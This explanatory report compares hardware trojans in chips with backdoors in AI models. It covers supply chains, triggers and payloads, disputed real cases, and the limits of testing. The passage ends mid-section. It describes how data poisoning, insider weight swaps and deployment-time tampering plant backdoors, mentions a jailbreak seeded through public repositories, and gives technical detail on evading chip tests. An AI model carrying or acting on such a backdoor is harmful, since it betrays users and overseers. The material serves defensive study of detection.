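# Hardware trojans in chips as an analogue for backdoors in AI models

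## How chips and AI models are made, and who could tamper with them

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, concealed change to a chip's circuitry that adds or alters behaviour against the interest of the chip's owner. The chip typically works normally until a particular input or moment activates the trojan. A model backdoor is the counterpart in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. It is a behaviour that someone has deliberately given the network and that appears only under conditions they chose. The people who rely on a chip or model have usually had no part in making it, although many other people have.

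### From specification to packaged chip

A chip starts as a specification of what the circuit has to do. Designers then describe the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. This code looks like a computer program, but it describes which small stores of bits the circuit has and how values move between them at each tick of the clock. Engineers call this form register-transfer level, or RTL. Design software translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. Further software places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a file with the geometry of every layer of the chip, often in a format called GDSII. *HW2VEC* (2021), a paper on machine learning for hardware security, traces this path from specification to RTL, netlist, GDSII and the bare die, the small piece of silicon that carries the circuit.

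Designers of digital chips usually assemble circuits from standard cells rather than drawing individual transistors. A standard cell is a ready-made block, such as a single logic gate, and comes in a library matched to a particular factory process.

Mask makers use the layout to produce masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. The factory then builds the circuit layer by layer on a silicon wafer, repeating a cycle that the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* lists as polishing, deposition, lithography, etching and ion implantation. Afterwards a packaging firm cuts the wafer into dies, seals each one in a protective case with external connections, and tests it.

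The design house, the company whose name is on the product, seldom writes the whole design itself. The OECD describes how specialist vendors license reusable blocks, called IP cores, for use in other firms' chips. These include processor cores, memory, and USB and HDMI interfaces. The design house also depends on electronic design automation software to manage billions of transistors. The software's maker need never see the customer's design, but the program rewrites that design several times between RTL and layout, and nobody reads the output gate by gate.

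The layout then goes to the foundry, a factory that makes chips from another company's design files. The foundry needs the whole layout to make the chip. *EVHA* (2022), a paper on a vision system for inspecting chips, cites this complete access to the design file as one reason researchers have worried more about foundries than about any other party in the chain. It also names packaging firms, test facilities and even end users as possible attackers. However, packagers receive physical dies, and adding logic to a die after fabrication is much harder than editing a file.

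### Why the designer seldom owns the factory

The reason is money. Design needs little physical capital and yields about half of the industry's value added, according to the OECD, while fabrication takes nearly two-thirds of its capital spending. *HW2VEC* put the cost of developing a new foundry at $5 billion in 2015. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* now reports that one factory for the most advanced processes can cost more than $30 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates the business, has budgeted $60 to $64 billion for capital spending in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

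A foundry can afford such sums because it spreads them over many customers. TSMC, which dates the dedicated foundry model to its own founding in 1987, says it served 534 customers and made 12,682 different products in 2025. A firm that sells a few dozen chips could not keep such a factory busy. Apple, Qualcomm and Nvidia therefore have no chip factories of their own, as *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on evading trojan detectors, points out. Some companies still design and make chips themselves, but the OECD notes that even these send part of their work to outside foundries.

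The same economics leave customers who distrust a manufacturer with few alternatives. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract-manufacturing market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, and the ten largest firms together held 96.5%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which uses the same data. These percentages exclude chips that companies make for themselves; Yole Group puts TSMC's share of all semiconductor manufacturing in 2025 at about 32%. *ATTRITION* cites a 2022 US Defense Department plan according to which 88% of microelectronics fabrication takes place overseas.

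These figures show that foundries have the opportunity to tamper with chips, not that any has done so. One employee with access to the files may be able to do it alone. A foundry with hundreds of customers would lose most of them if one caught it tampering. It is disputed whether anyone has ever found a hardware trojan in a commercial chip.

### One altered circuit, inserted at two different points

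Suppose a processor checks that a program has the right privileges before letting it access protected memory. An attacker adds a few gates that compare incoming data with a fixed 64-bit pattern and, if it matches, force the check to allow access. On every other input, the processor behaves as it should. The pattern is the trigger, which is the input, state or moment that activates a trojan. Overriding the check is the payload, which is what the trojan does once active.

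In design-stage insertion, the attacker adds the trojan before the layout is finished. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) marks three possible sources on a diagram of the chip's life cycle: a rogue designer or team inside the company, a block from an outside vendor, and the design software, which could add the gates while converting one form of the design into the next. *Design for Assurance* (2023) concentrates on the vendor, who can write the extra circuit into the RTL or netlist of a block and tune it so that only rare conditions trigger it. The block still meets the customer's specification, but it also has a function the customer did not ask for.

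Every later step copies the addition, so the netlist, the layout, the masks and each chip all contain the 64-bit comparison. Many inspection methods compare a suspect chip with a golden reference, which is a chip, layout or model known to be clean. Here, an inspector who compares the chip with the layout will find that they match, because both contain the trojan.

*Design for Assurance* mentions that no strict line separates a hardware trojan from a design flaw that tests rarely reach. A trojan is intentional by definition. An inspector may find a dangerous circuit, such as one that opens protected memory on one odd input, but can't tell from the gates alone whether someone planned it.

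In fabrication-stage insertion, the design house finishes a clean layout and someone changes it afterwards. The design house still has its own copy of the file, so a golden reference exists, and the chip departs from it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how little the attacker may need. Someone could intercept the layout on its way to the foundry or break into the portal where customers submit their files, or a single foundry employee could edit an intermediate copy. In the attack the paper studies, the intruder only swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. Mask making and production then run as usual, and nobody else at the factory has to take part. The paper presents a change of this type for Ibex, a small processor core, that gives a program privileges it should not have, similar to the example above.

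With a reference, the inspector's task is well defined but still difficult. Two chips made from the same layout always differ slightly in their physical properties, an effect called process variation, and *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) warns that these differences can mask a change made at the foundry. The same paper also treats an insider at the design house as a hard case, because he can see the entire design and place the trojan anywhere in it.

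Research on detection has largely split along this line. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is benign when it leaves the design house, so they exclude rogue employees, subverted software and malicious blocks. *Design for Assurance* makes the opposite choice and excludes trojans that are already in silicon. Both are sensible ways to limit a study, but a method that does well under one assumption has not been shown to work under the other, and a chip buyer could face either attacker.

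### From web pages to weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It has billions of weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and developers set them by training the model rather than by writing them by hand.

Developers first collect data by copying web pages, forums and code repositories, licensing other material, and having existing models generate more. They filter the data and use it for pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For the later stages, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists midtraining on subjects such as code and mathematics, supervised finetuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs over others. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints,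 along the way. Finally, they either run the finished model on servers and sell access or publish the weights for anyone to download.

More people can tamper with an AI model at the first stage, when its training data is collected, than at any later one. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence the data, although they control only a tiny share of it and cannot know whether a developer will collect their page. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a "spray and pray" operation. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so a tiny share may suffice. They report one case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safeguards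 of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

Tampering with the later stages mostly takes an insider, because developers keep the data for those stages private. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne offer no measurements, but they think companies probably also vet this data less strictly than web data, where companies expect attacks. After training, someone with access to the stored weights could replace the file with one from a separate, poisoned training run. Outsiders can attempt a cruder substitution by publishing an altered copy of an open model on a page that imitates the original one.

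The last opportunity to tamper comes at deployment, when the model is combined with standing instructions, stored memory, plugins and tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can tamper with these and leave the weights unchanged. Even a perfect inspection of the weights would miss such an attack, much as a perfect image of a chip would miss malicious software running on it.

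The insiders who could tamper with an AI model include junior engineers, who handle training data and weights every day without attracting much notice. They also include executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access, as Banerjee and Aarne observe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading developers have conceded that their current security cannot defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Zingg and colleagues also count the developer itself as a possible attacker. This matters more for AI models than for chips, because one company commonly chooses the data, runs the training and keeps the weights, without sending a finished design to a separate factory.

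### The same example in a model

A backdoored model might normally write sound code. When a request contains a particular phrase, it instead writes code with a subtle flaw that lets an attacker bypass a login. The phrase is the trigger and the flawed code is the payload.

If someone planted this behaviour through the training data, the case resembles design-stage insertion. The developer's own training run produced the weights, so there is no clean version to compare them with. If the training run was clean and an intruder replaced the file afterwards, the case is closer to fabrication-stage insertion and is easier to detect. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the checksum. A developer who recorded the checksum of the true weights somewhere the intruder could not reach can use it to detect the swap. Banerjee and Aarne recommend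 signing checkpoints at every stage of development for this reason. A checksum shows only that the file has not changed since the checksum was recorded, so it cannot reveal a backdoor introduced during training.

Zingg and colleagues explain that retraining a model from trusted ingredients does not provide a clean reference in practice, even for the few models whose developers publish weights, data and training code together. Running the same code twice on the same data does not give the same weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering, and hardly anyone could afford the second run. Users therefore cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data. Reading the data instead helps little when there is too much of it to examine in depth.

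### What an inspector has to go on

A buyer who distrusts the whole history of a chip or model has to rely on finished-product inspection, which means testing or examining the product without relying on how it was made. For the processor, that could mean feeding it inputs, measuring its power use, or taking it apart under a microscope. For the model, it means trying prompts and analysing the weights. Zingg and colleagues stress that the weights have no clear, human-readable link to behaviour.

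An inspector who finds gates that disable the memory check, or a phrase that reliably brings out flawed code, has learned something definite about that chip or model. A negative result is harder to interpret. The object may be clean, or the inspector may never have tried the right 64 bits, or may have compared the chip with a layout that already contained the extra gates. Showing that a chip matches its layout therefore doesn't establish that it contains no trojan, and failing to set off a backdoor with a set of prompts doesn't establish that the model has none. The question is how far inspecting the finished chip or model can support those stronger conclusions.

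## What counts as a hardware trojan, and whether any has been found

In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) count a change to a circuit as a trojan only if it is both intentional and malicious. They add that a trojan must pass all the tests that manufacturers commonly run, since otherwise the factory would reject the chip. Because an inspector can't determine intent by examining the gates, they classify trojans by features an engineer can describe, such as where the change enters, what triggers it and what it does.

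Some authors use "backdoor" for something the chip's designer put in and "trojan" for a change somebody else made. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, start from roughly this distinction, associating trojans with altered masks and outside design blocks, and backdoors with insiders at the design house. But they concede that it makes little difference to someone examining a finished chip, who seldom knows who added a feature or at what stage. The same is true for a buyer, which is a good reason to use "hardware trojan" for both.

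### Origin, trigger and payload

Shakya and colleagues list five phases at which a trojan can enter: specification, design, fabrication, testing, and assembly and packaging. A corrupt test house is dangerous mainly because it can pass chips that someone else has altered. A buyer may trust or distrust the block vendor, the design house and the foundry separately, which gives seven combinations with at least one suspect. Most design houses that trust their own staff still have to suspect both their vendors and their foundry. Anyone who buys an off-the-shelf chip has to suspect all three.

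An always-on trojan starts working when the chip receives power. Other trojans stay inactive until triggered, from either inside or outside the chip. The simplest internal trigger is a counter. On a chip running at a billion clock ticks a second, a 40-bit counter reaches its limit about 18 minutes after the chip starts. The trigger can also be a physical condition, such as a temperature above 55°C, or an analogue quantity, such as the charge on a capacitor. External triggers include a pattern in the data a user sends and a signal from another component on the same board.

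The choice of trigger depends on what the attacker can reach. A counter needs no outside input, so it suits a machine that is cut off from every network, but it activates the payload in every altered chip that stays on long enough. An input pattern lets the attacker choose when to activate the payload and in which machines, and can keep other people from using the trojan, but the attacker needs a way to deliver the pattern.

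Payloads fall into four broad groups:

- **Leaking information.** A chip that encrypts data might contain one extra switch that sends the unencrypted data to the output instead. A subtler trojan can reveal a secret key through small variations in power use.
- **Altering a function.** An error checker might accept data that it should reject, or a processor might skip a privilege check.
- **Denying service.** The chip might stop responding, drain the battery or disable a part of the system that depends on it.
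- **Causing early wear.** A steady current through a wire can gradually move the metal atoms until the wire breaks, an effect called electromigration. The chip passes its tests and fails months or years too soon.

An always-on trojan can't do anything conspicuous, or the first test would reveal it, so it tends to leak information quietly or shorten the chip's life. Trojans don't always add circuitry, so a definition shouldn't require it. Someone at a foundry can instead make a wire thinner, change the doping of a transistor (the impurities that determine how it conducts) or, as Dorschel and colleagues showed, swap one standard cell for another.

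### What resembles a trojan

Several other things produce similar trouble for the owner, but lack one or more parts of the definition.

| | Deliberate | Hidden from the owner | In the chip's circuitry | Meant to work against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design bug | No | Yes, and usually from the designer | Yes | No |
| Undocumented debugging feature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
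| Counterfeit part | Yes | Yes | The part itself is false | Usually a fraud for profit |
| Disclosed kill switch | Yes | No | Often | Depends on who controls it |
| Implant on a circuit board | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Counterfeits are the best documented of these. In 2008 the FBI reported that about 3,500 counterfeit Cisco network components had been found in the United States, some of them in military and government systems. The counterfeiters seem to have wanted money, and their products were noticeably poor in quality and failed often. A counterfeit chip could also contain a trojan, but the fact that it is counterfeit isn't evidence that it does.

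A board implant is an extra component that someone attaches to the circuit board around the chips. It can do as much damage as a trojan, even if every chip on the board matches its layout. An inspector would find it by comparing the board with its drawings, which is far easier than examining billions of transistors.

Debugging features cause the most disputes because they differ from a trojan only in their purpose. Manufacturers need access to the inside of a chip to test it and to find out why returned parts failed. If this access still works in the chips they sell, an outsider who discovers it can use it too. The chip then has a serious, undisclosed security hole that someone built deliberately, but it may not be a trojan if it was meant for debugging.

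### How little circuitry a general-purpose trojan needs

In 2008, *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, by King, Tucek and colleagues at the University of Illinois, showed that an attacker needs few gates to take control of a whole computer. IBM researchers had earlier designed a trojan with an area of 406 gates, but it could only leak the key from one particular encryption circuit. The Illinois group wanted hardware that would support many attacks, with the details left to software the attacker could write later.

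"Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware" (2008) describes two altered versions of Leon3, an open-source processor design with 1,787,958 logic gates. In the first, a particular sequence of bytes turns off the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. An unprivileged program can then find the operating system's record of the program's user identity and change it to gain full control of the machine. This version needed 959 extra gates, an increase of about 0.05%.

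The second version has a hidden operating mode, which the paper calls shadow mode, in which the processor runs the attacker's instructions from a small reserved part of its cache, the fast memory inside the processor. These instructions are hidden from the operating system. Shadow mode added 1,341 gates, an increase of about 0.08%. The attacker can load new instructions by sending a network packet that the operating system inspects and throws away. King and colleagues used shadow mode to let anyone log in to any account with a password of their choosing and, in a separate simulation, to steal other users' passwords.

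The two alterations took 68 and 117 lines in a design of about 11,000 lines, and the processor still ran at its normal speed. Logging in through the hidden mode and stealing a file slowed other programs by an average of 1.34%, compared with 1.32% for the same theft with the genuine password, so almost all of the slowdown came from the theft itself. Leaving the hidden mode on permanently raised the slowdown to 13%, which a careful user might notice.

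This was a design-stage attack. The researchers edited the processor's source code and ran it on a reprogrammable development board, so they did not show that a foundry could make the same changes to a finished layout. Even so, an inspector can't assume that a more damaging trojan needs more circuitry, because most of the complexity can be added later as software.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

The best-known claim about a commercial chip concerns the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. The American company Actel designed it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Actel later became part of Microsemi. Military and industrial customers used the chip, and according to its documentation, nobody could read their configuration back out of it.

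Skorobogatov and Woods tested this promise through the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection for testing. They learned the ordinary commands from Actel's software, tried the remaining ones, and measured the chip's power use as it responded. One of the unknown functions required a 128-bit key. They recovered the key in about a day using their own measuring technique, and estimated that conventional power analysis would take about 2,000 years. The key let them read the customer's configuration and rewrite protected memory.

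They concluded that this could not be a mistake, because the function was part of the chip's security scheme and they found traces of it in files that came with Actel's design software. This is good evidence that Actel built the function deliberately, but much weaker evidence of why it did so.

Microsemi replied that the researchers had found an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces the company's statement, which said that this facility was disabled in all shipped devices and that nobody could enter it without the customer's passcode. Worried customers could also choose a setting that shut it off entirely. The researchers answered that their technique could also extract the passcode, that one key worked across four product families, and that Actel had not told customers about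 a special fuse needed for full protection. They also reported a way around the strictest setting.

A security researcher quoted by Schneier offered a more ordinary explanation. Actel might have bought the JTAG circuitry as a ready-made block without knowing everything in it, or might have considered the function a debugging aid. He thought the foundry was very unlikely to have added something so complex, although it could perhaps have changed a single bit to enable a feature that Actel had meant to disable.

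Much of the press coverage was about China. An early draft became public by accident in May 2012, and blogs reported that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors into American chips. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies that he and Woods ever claimed this. But the same page reprints a letter to government officials that describes the chip as "manufactured in China" and the backdoor as "inserted by the manufacturer", wording that readers could easily misunderstand. The letter also includes a request for funding to develop the scanning technique, so the researchers stood to gain from an alarming result.

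According to Skorobogatov, Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that this was the factory test interface. The remaining disagreement is largely about definitions. Skorobogatov and Woods call an undocumented feature a backdoor if it gives access to the customer's design when such access is supposed to be impossible. The ProASIC3 meets this definition, which is based on effects. The definition used by Shakya and colleagues requires malice, and nobody has produced evidence that Actel intended to harm its customers. The function came from the design side, so this isn't a case of a foundry tampering with a customer's chip.

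### Cards, motherboards and wallets

A 2024 case raised the same question of purpose. Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab examined contactless cards from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics that are compatible with MIFARE Classic, a system widely used for door locks and transport tickets. He found that one model accepts a hidden key that the customer did not set and that is the same on every card. Someone who knows this key and has the card for a few minutes can recover the customer's own keys and copy the card.

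This is closer to a trojan than a forgotten debugging port is, because the hidden key defeats the card's only purpose. But a manufacturer could have wanted such a key for testing or for handling returned cards. Every card of this model has the same key, so it was very probably part of the original design rather than a change a foundry made without the designer's knowledge.

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese spies had hidden tiny components on server motherboards during their manufacture for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all strongly disputed this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security both found no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. No technical evidence for the story has ever become public,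 and outsiders can't check it without a board to examine. Even if every detail were true, these would be implants on circuit boards, and the boards' own chips could have been unaltered.

In autumn 2026, implants were found in resold hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to people's cryptocurrency. Resellers handle finished devices and have no access to a foundry's files, so this too is tampering after manufacture. But it shows that criminals as well as governments will tamper with hardware when the reward is large enough.

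### What the public record contains

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a foundry, or someone working inside one, inserted a trojan into a customer's chip.

The technical literature can easily give a different impression. In a passage about trojans inserted during fabrication, *ATTRITION* lists three that researchers have "discovered and demonstrated" in silicon. One is the backdoor in a military-grade chip, and the other two are trojans that researchers made themselves. In *Trojan Taxonomy*, Rosenfeld mentions recent reports of trojans in chips for military equipment, citing a single magazine article, IEEE Spectrum's "The Hunt for the Kill Switch". As papers cite one another, they state such claims more firmly without adding evidence.

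Other kinds of tampering are well established. King and colleagues list several cases, including iPods that Apple shipped with a computer virus in 2006, external hard drives that sent personal data to an attacker, and typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow that Russian agents modified in transit. They note that none of these involved malicious circuits. Documents that Edward Snowden disclosed from 2013 onwards showed US National Security Agency (NSA) staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing altered firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), and sending the equipment on.

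### Rare, or merely unseen

One explanation for the lack of known cases is that attackers seldom need a foundry, because stolen passwords, software flaws and intercepted shipments usually give them the same access with less trouble. The NSA, for example, could intercept a router on its way to a chosen customer, shortly before it went into use. Someone who alters a chip at the foundry has to act much earlier, often without knowing where each chip will end up, and can't undo the change if it goes wrong. A foundry that took part would also risk its whole business.

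Technical difficulty is a weaker reason to expect few cases. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) inserted trojans into a finished chip layout with the procedure engineers normally use for late corrections. They had a chip made with four encryption circuits, each containing a trojan that leaked the secret key through the chip's power use, and the attack worked on every sample they tested. They report that the entire attack takes little more than an hour. A real attacker would still need access to the layout file, which an insider may already have, and, for this trojan, a way to measure the chip's power use once it was in service.

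The other explanation is that trojans exist and nobody has found them. Very few buyers take chips apart to look, and those who do can examine only a few chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes how a foundry could exploit this by altering only some of the chips in a batch, such as those for smart cards used to log in to a bank. The foundry would have to pay for a second set of masks, but a valuable enough target could justify the cost. It would not need to track the altered chips, because the attack could later start in all of them automatically.

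Suppose that 10 chips in a batch of 100 contain a trojan, and that an inspector destroys five at random and examines them without making a single error. The chance that all five are clean is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58.

The inspector would therefore miss the trojan more often than not. Even when someone finds a trojan, the public may not hear about it. An intelligence service may keep the discovery secret so that it can watch the attacker, and a company may do so to avoid alarming its customers.

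The more likely it is that a foundry trojan would have been found and made public, the more the lack of confirmed cases counts against such trojans being in use. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are in use. If an existing trojan had a 90% chance of being found and published by now, the lack of confirmed cases should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 5%, the estimate should fall to about 49%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real chance of discovery. It is probably much closer to 5% than to 90%, though, because few chips have been examined and there are strong reasons for secrecy.

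The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that the attack is rare. The availability of easier methods is better evidence, because attackers are known to have used them. It suggests that foundry trojans are uncommon compared with other ways of tampering with equipment, but it doesn't rule out a few against targets that no easier method would reach. Attackers would also take the most care to avoid discovery in those cases. But a theory that treats every failure to find a trojan as a sign of the attacker's skill can't be disproved, and it doesn't help a buyer decide how much to spend on inspection.

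Because researchers lack real trojans to study, they have mostly had to test detection methods on ones they built themselves. Shakya and colleagues complain that these "home-grown" examples may suit one method and give very different results with another. They created a shared collection of test circuits, each with a trojan planted by hand after they looked for the places where it would be hardest to detect. This lets researchers compare detectors fairly, but nobody can check whether the planted trojans resemble what a real attacker would build until a real one is found.

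## Why functional testing misses a rare trigger

Factories test the chips they make because a speck of dust or a misaligned layer can break a wire or join two that should be separate. A machine applies a series of inputs to each chip and compares the outputs with those engineers computed in advance from the netlist. This functional testing is good at finding broken chips, but it misses a trojan that stays inactive during the test, because every output is still correct.

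### What fault coverage measures

Engineers can't try every possible input, so they work from a list of simple faults. The standard list has two faults for each line in the circuit, one where the line is stuck at 0 and one where it is stuck at 1. A test detects a stuck-at fault if it tries to set the line to the opposite value and the error reaches an output. Software picks a short set of inputs that detects as many faults as possible, and the percentage detected is called the fault coverage.

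The list contains only lines in the intended circuit, so coverage can reach 100% without any test of a trojan's gates. *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing* (Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gap with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The input pairs (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are enough to detect every stuck-at fault on the gate, so the software may leave out (0,0). If the surrounding circuit rarely produces (0,0), an attacker can use that pair as a trigger.

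In *Modeling and Test Generation for Combinational Hardware Trojans*, Zhou, Guin and Agrawal (2018) counted how many trojans could escape detection in this way in a tiny circuit with six inputs and 18 lines. Nine tests detected all of the circuit's stuck-at faults. The same tests missed only 19 (3%) of the 605 possible trojans that had a one-signal trigger and could change the circuit's output. With four-signal triggers, they missed 120,424 (41%) of 294,538 possible trojans.

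A tester could catch all of these by applying all 64 possible input combinations to the circuit, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. The tester also needs a clean netlist to determine the expected outputs. If the trojan entered at the design stage, those outputs already include its effects, and someone would have to search the design for suspicious logic.

### How long a random search takes

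Suppose a chip's trojan activates when *k* input bits match a fixed pattern, and a tester applies 100 million random inputs per second. Each input has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of matching, so the first match takes 2^*k* inputs on average. For 24 bits, that is about 16.8 million inputs, or 0.17 seconds, and each extra bit doubles the time.

| Trigger | Average time until it activates |
|---|---|
| One 24-bit pattern | 0.17 seconds |
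| One 32-bit pattern | 43 seconds |
| One 64-bit pattern | 5,800 years |
| Two different 24-bit patterns, with any gap between them | 0.34 seconds |
| Two different 24-bit patterns, one immediately after the other | 33 days |
| Three different 24-bit patterns in immediate succession | 1.5 million years |
| One 24-bit pattern, counted 1,000 times | 2.8 minutes |
| A 40-bit counter of clock ticks | 3 hours, whatever the inputs |

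Requiring a sequence of inputs makes a trigger much harder to find only if a wrong input resets the trojan to the start of the sequence. The probabilities of the patterns then multiply, so two 24-bit patterns are as hard to hit as one 48-bit pattern. If the trojan keeps a record of the first pattern indefinitely, the tester can find the two one at a time, and the waiting times only add. They also add for a counter that never resets.

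A trigger that counts clock ticks is different because testers can't speed it up by choosing inputs. At the table's assumed rate of 100 million ticks a second, any test shorter than three hours would miss the trojan. But the attacker has to wait too, and a 64-bit counter would take too long to be useful.

A minute of random testing has about a 1 in 3 billion chance of hitting the 64-bit pattern. The attacker, who knows the pattern, needs only one input. Using a thousand testers at once would shorten the average search to about six years, but the attacker could undo that by adding 10 bits to the pattern.

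Even a test that happens to trigger the trojan may not reveal it. In the earlier example, where the trojan overrides a processor's privilege check, a test would show an error only if it included a forbidden operation while the trojan was active. If the program already had permission, the output would be correct.

### Aiming tests at rare signals

A tester with a clean netlist can choose inputs based on what happens inside the circuit instead of relying on chance, as Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues proposed in *MERO* in 2009. They assumed that an attacker would build a trigger from several rare values of internal signals, because an ordinary test would be very unlikely to produce them all at once.

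One method for generating tests first simulated the clean circuit with 100,000 random inputs and recorded how often each internal signal was 0 or 1. A signal counted as rare if it took one of those values for at most 20% of the inputs. The method then went through the inputs, starting with those that produced the most rare values, and flipped one bit at a time, keeping each flip that produced more rare values. It stopped once every rare signal had taken its rare value at least 1,000 times.

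The tests don't aim at any particular combination of signals. The idea is that if each signal takes its rare value often enough, the combination the attacker chose will probably come up as well. For a trigger made from *q* independent signals, the expected number of activations is

S = c × N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

Here N is the minimum number of times each signal takes its rare value, p₂ to p_q are the probabilities that each signal after the first takes its rare value, and c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. With N = 1,000, c = 1 and probabilities of 0.2, a four-signal trigger should activate 8 times, but an eight-signal trigger should activate only 0.013 times, so the tests would almost certainly miss it.

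Chakraborty and colleagues tried the method in simulation on eight standard benchmark circuits. These were the average percentages of planted trojans that each set of tests detected:

| Tests | Two-signal triggers | Four-signal triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard stuck-at tests | 58% | 13% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 88% | 72% |
| MERO, about 14,500 inputs | 94% | 83% |

MERO detected more trojans than random testing and used about 85% fewer inputs. It consistently needed fewer inputs, but its gain in detection varied across circuits. For four-signal triggers, two of the eight circuits account for the entire average improvement, and random inputs did better than MERO on three of the others. The circuits were small, with about 1,000 to 6,500 signals, and the researchers built the trojans from the same rare signals that the tests were designed to exercise.

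MERO's tests activated 93.5% of the four-signal triggers but detected only 83% of the trojans, because some activated trojans caused errors that never reached an output. Trojans with counters are harder to detect. On one circuit, the detection rate fell from 92% for a trojan with no counter to 77% for one with a 32-state counter, although random inputs did much worse, at 47%.

The assumption that triggers use rare signals is also too narrow. Dupuis and colleagues built two-signal triggers from signals that each easily took both values. In three benchmark circuits, about 2.5% of these triggers never activated during a million random inputs, even though some input could activate each one. A tester would have to consider every such combination, because an attacker could use any one of them. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that a circuit with just 451 gates has about 100 billion possible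 trojans with up to four trigger signals.

For each stuck-at fault and every other line in the circuit, Zhou and colleagues generated tests that detected the fault both with that line at 0 and with it at 1. On a circuit with 307 lines, this required almost 100,000 tests. These caught all the one-signal trojans that the factory tests had missed, but only 85% of those with four-signal triggers. The same number of random inputs caught 53%. Zhou and colleagues argue that such long tests are practical because a tester needs to run them on only one chip. Testing one chip is enough only if the foundry altered every chip in the batch.

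Designers can also add circuitry that makes rare values easier to produce during a test. Dupuis and colleagues criticise some researchers for evaluating this idea by planting trojans in the original circuit before adding the test circuitry. A real foundry would receive the finished layout and could choose a trigger that the added circuitry didn't expose.

### When a self-test gives the right answer for the wrong circuit

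Many chips can also test themselves, often each time they are switched on. In a typical built-in self-test, one small circuit generates a fixed series of random-looking inputs, and another compresses the responses into a short number called a signature. The chip compares this signature with a stored correct value. Generating the inputs on the chip saves memory, since a complete set of stored tests for a design with millions of gates can take several gigabits.

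Different responses can compress to the same signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) puts the chance of this at 1 in 2^*n* for an *n*-bit signature. For the usual 32 bits, that is about 1 in 4.3 billion, which is negligible for an accidental defect. But an attacker who knows the fixed inputs can simulate different versions of a trojan until the signature matches. The paper puts the average at 2^31 attempts (about 2 billion), which is feasible on ordinary computers.

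*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a trojan in the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to create secret keys. By changing the doping of some transistors, the researchers fixed most of the generator's internal state, so that each 128-bit output depended on only 32 random bits. Anyone who knew the fixed values could try every possible output. The altered design still passed a standard set of randomness tests. The researchers also chose the fixed values so that it passed the generator's built-in self-test, which for security reasons was its only functional test.

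This trojan had no trigger, so the tester could run the altered circuit any number of times and still get the right signature. However, the attacker had to know both the design and the test procedure, which Becker and colleagues consider the main practical obstacle.

Dubrova and colleagues therefore propose keeping the test inputs secret until the foundry has finished its work. The chip's owner could then program in a key that determines the inputs, or a remote system could send different test settings each time. Both methods would stop an attacker from preparing a matching signature in advance, but they wouldn't help much against a 64-bit trigger, because the altered circuit would behave correctly under almost any set of inputs.

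### A trigger made from stored charge

Attackers normally need a longer pattern or counter to make a trigger harder to activate by accident, and that takes more gates. Dupuis and colleagues suggest that large triggers may show up in measurements of a chip's power use. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trigger that is both small and hard to activate by accident.

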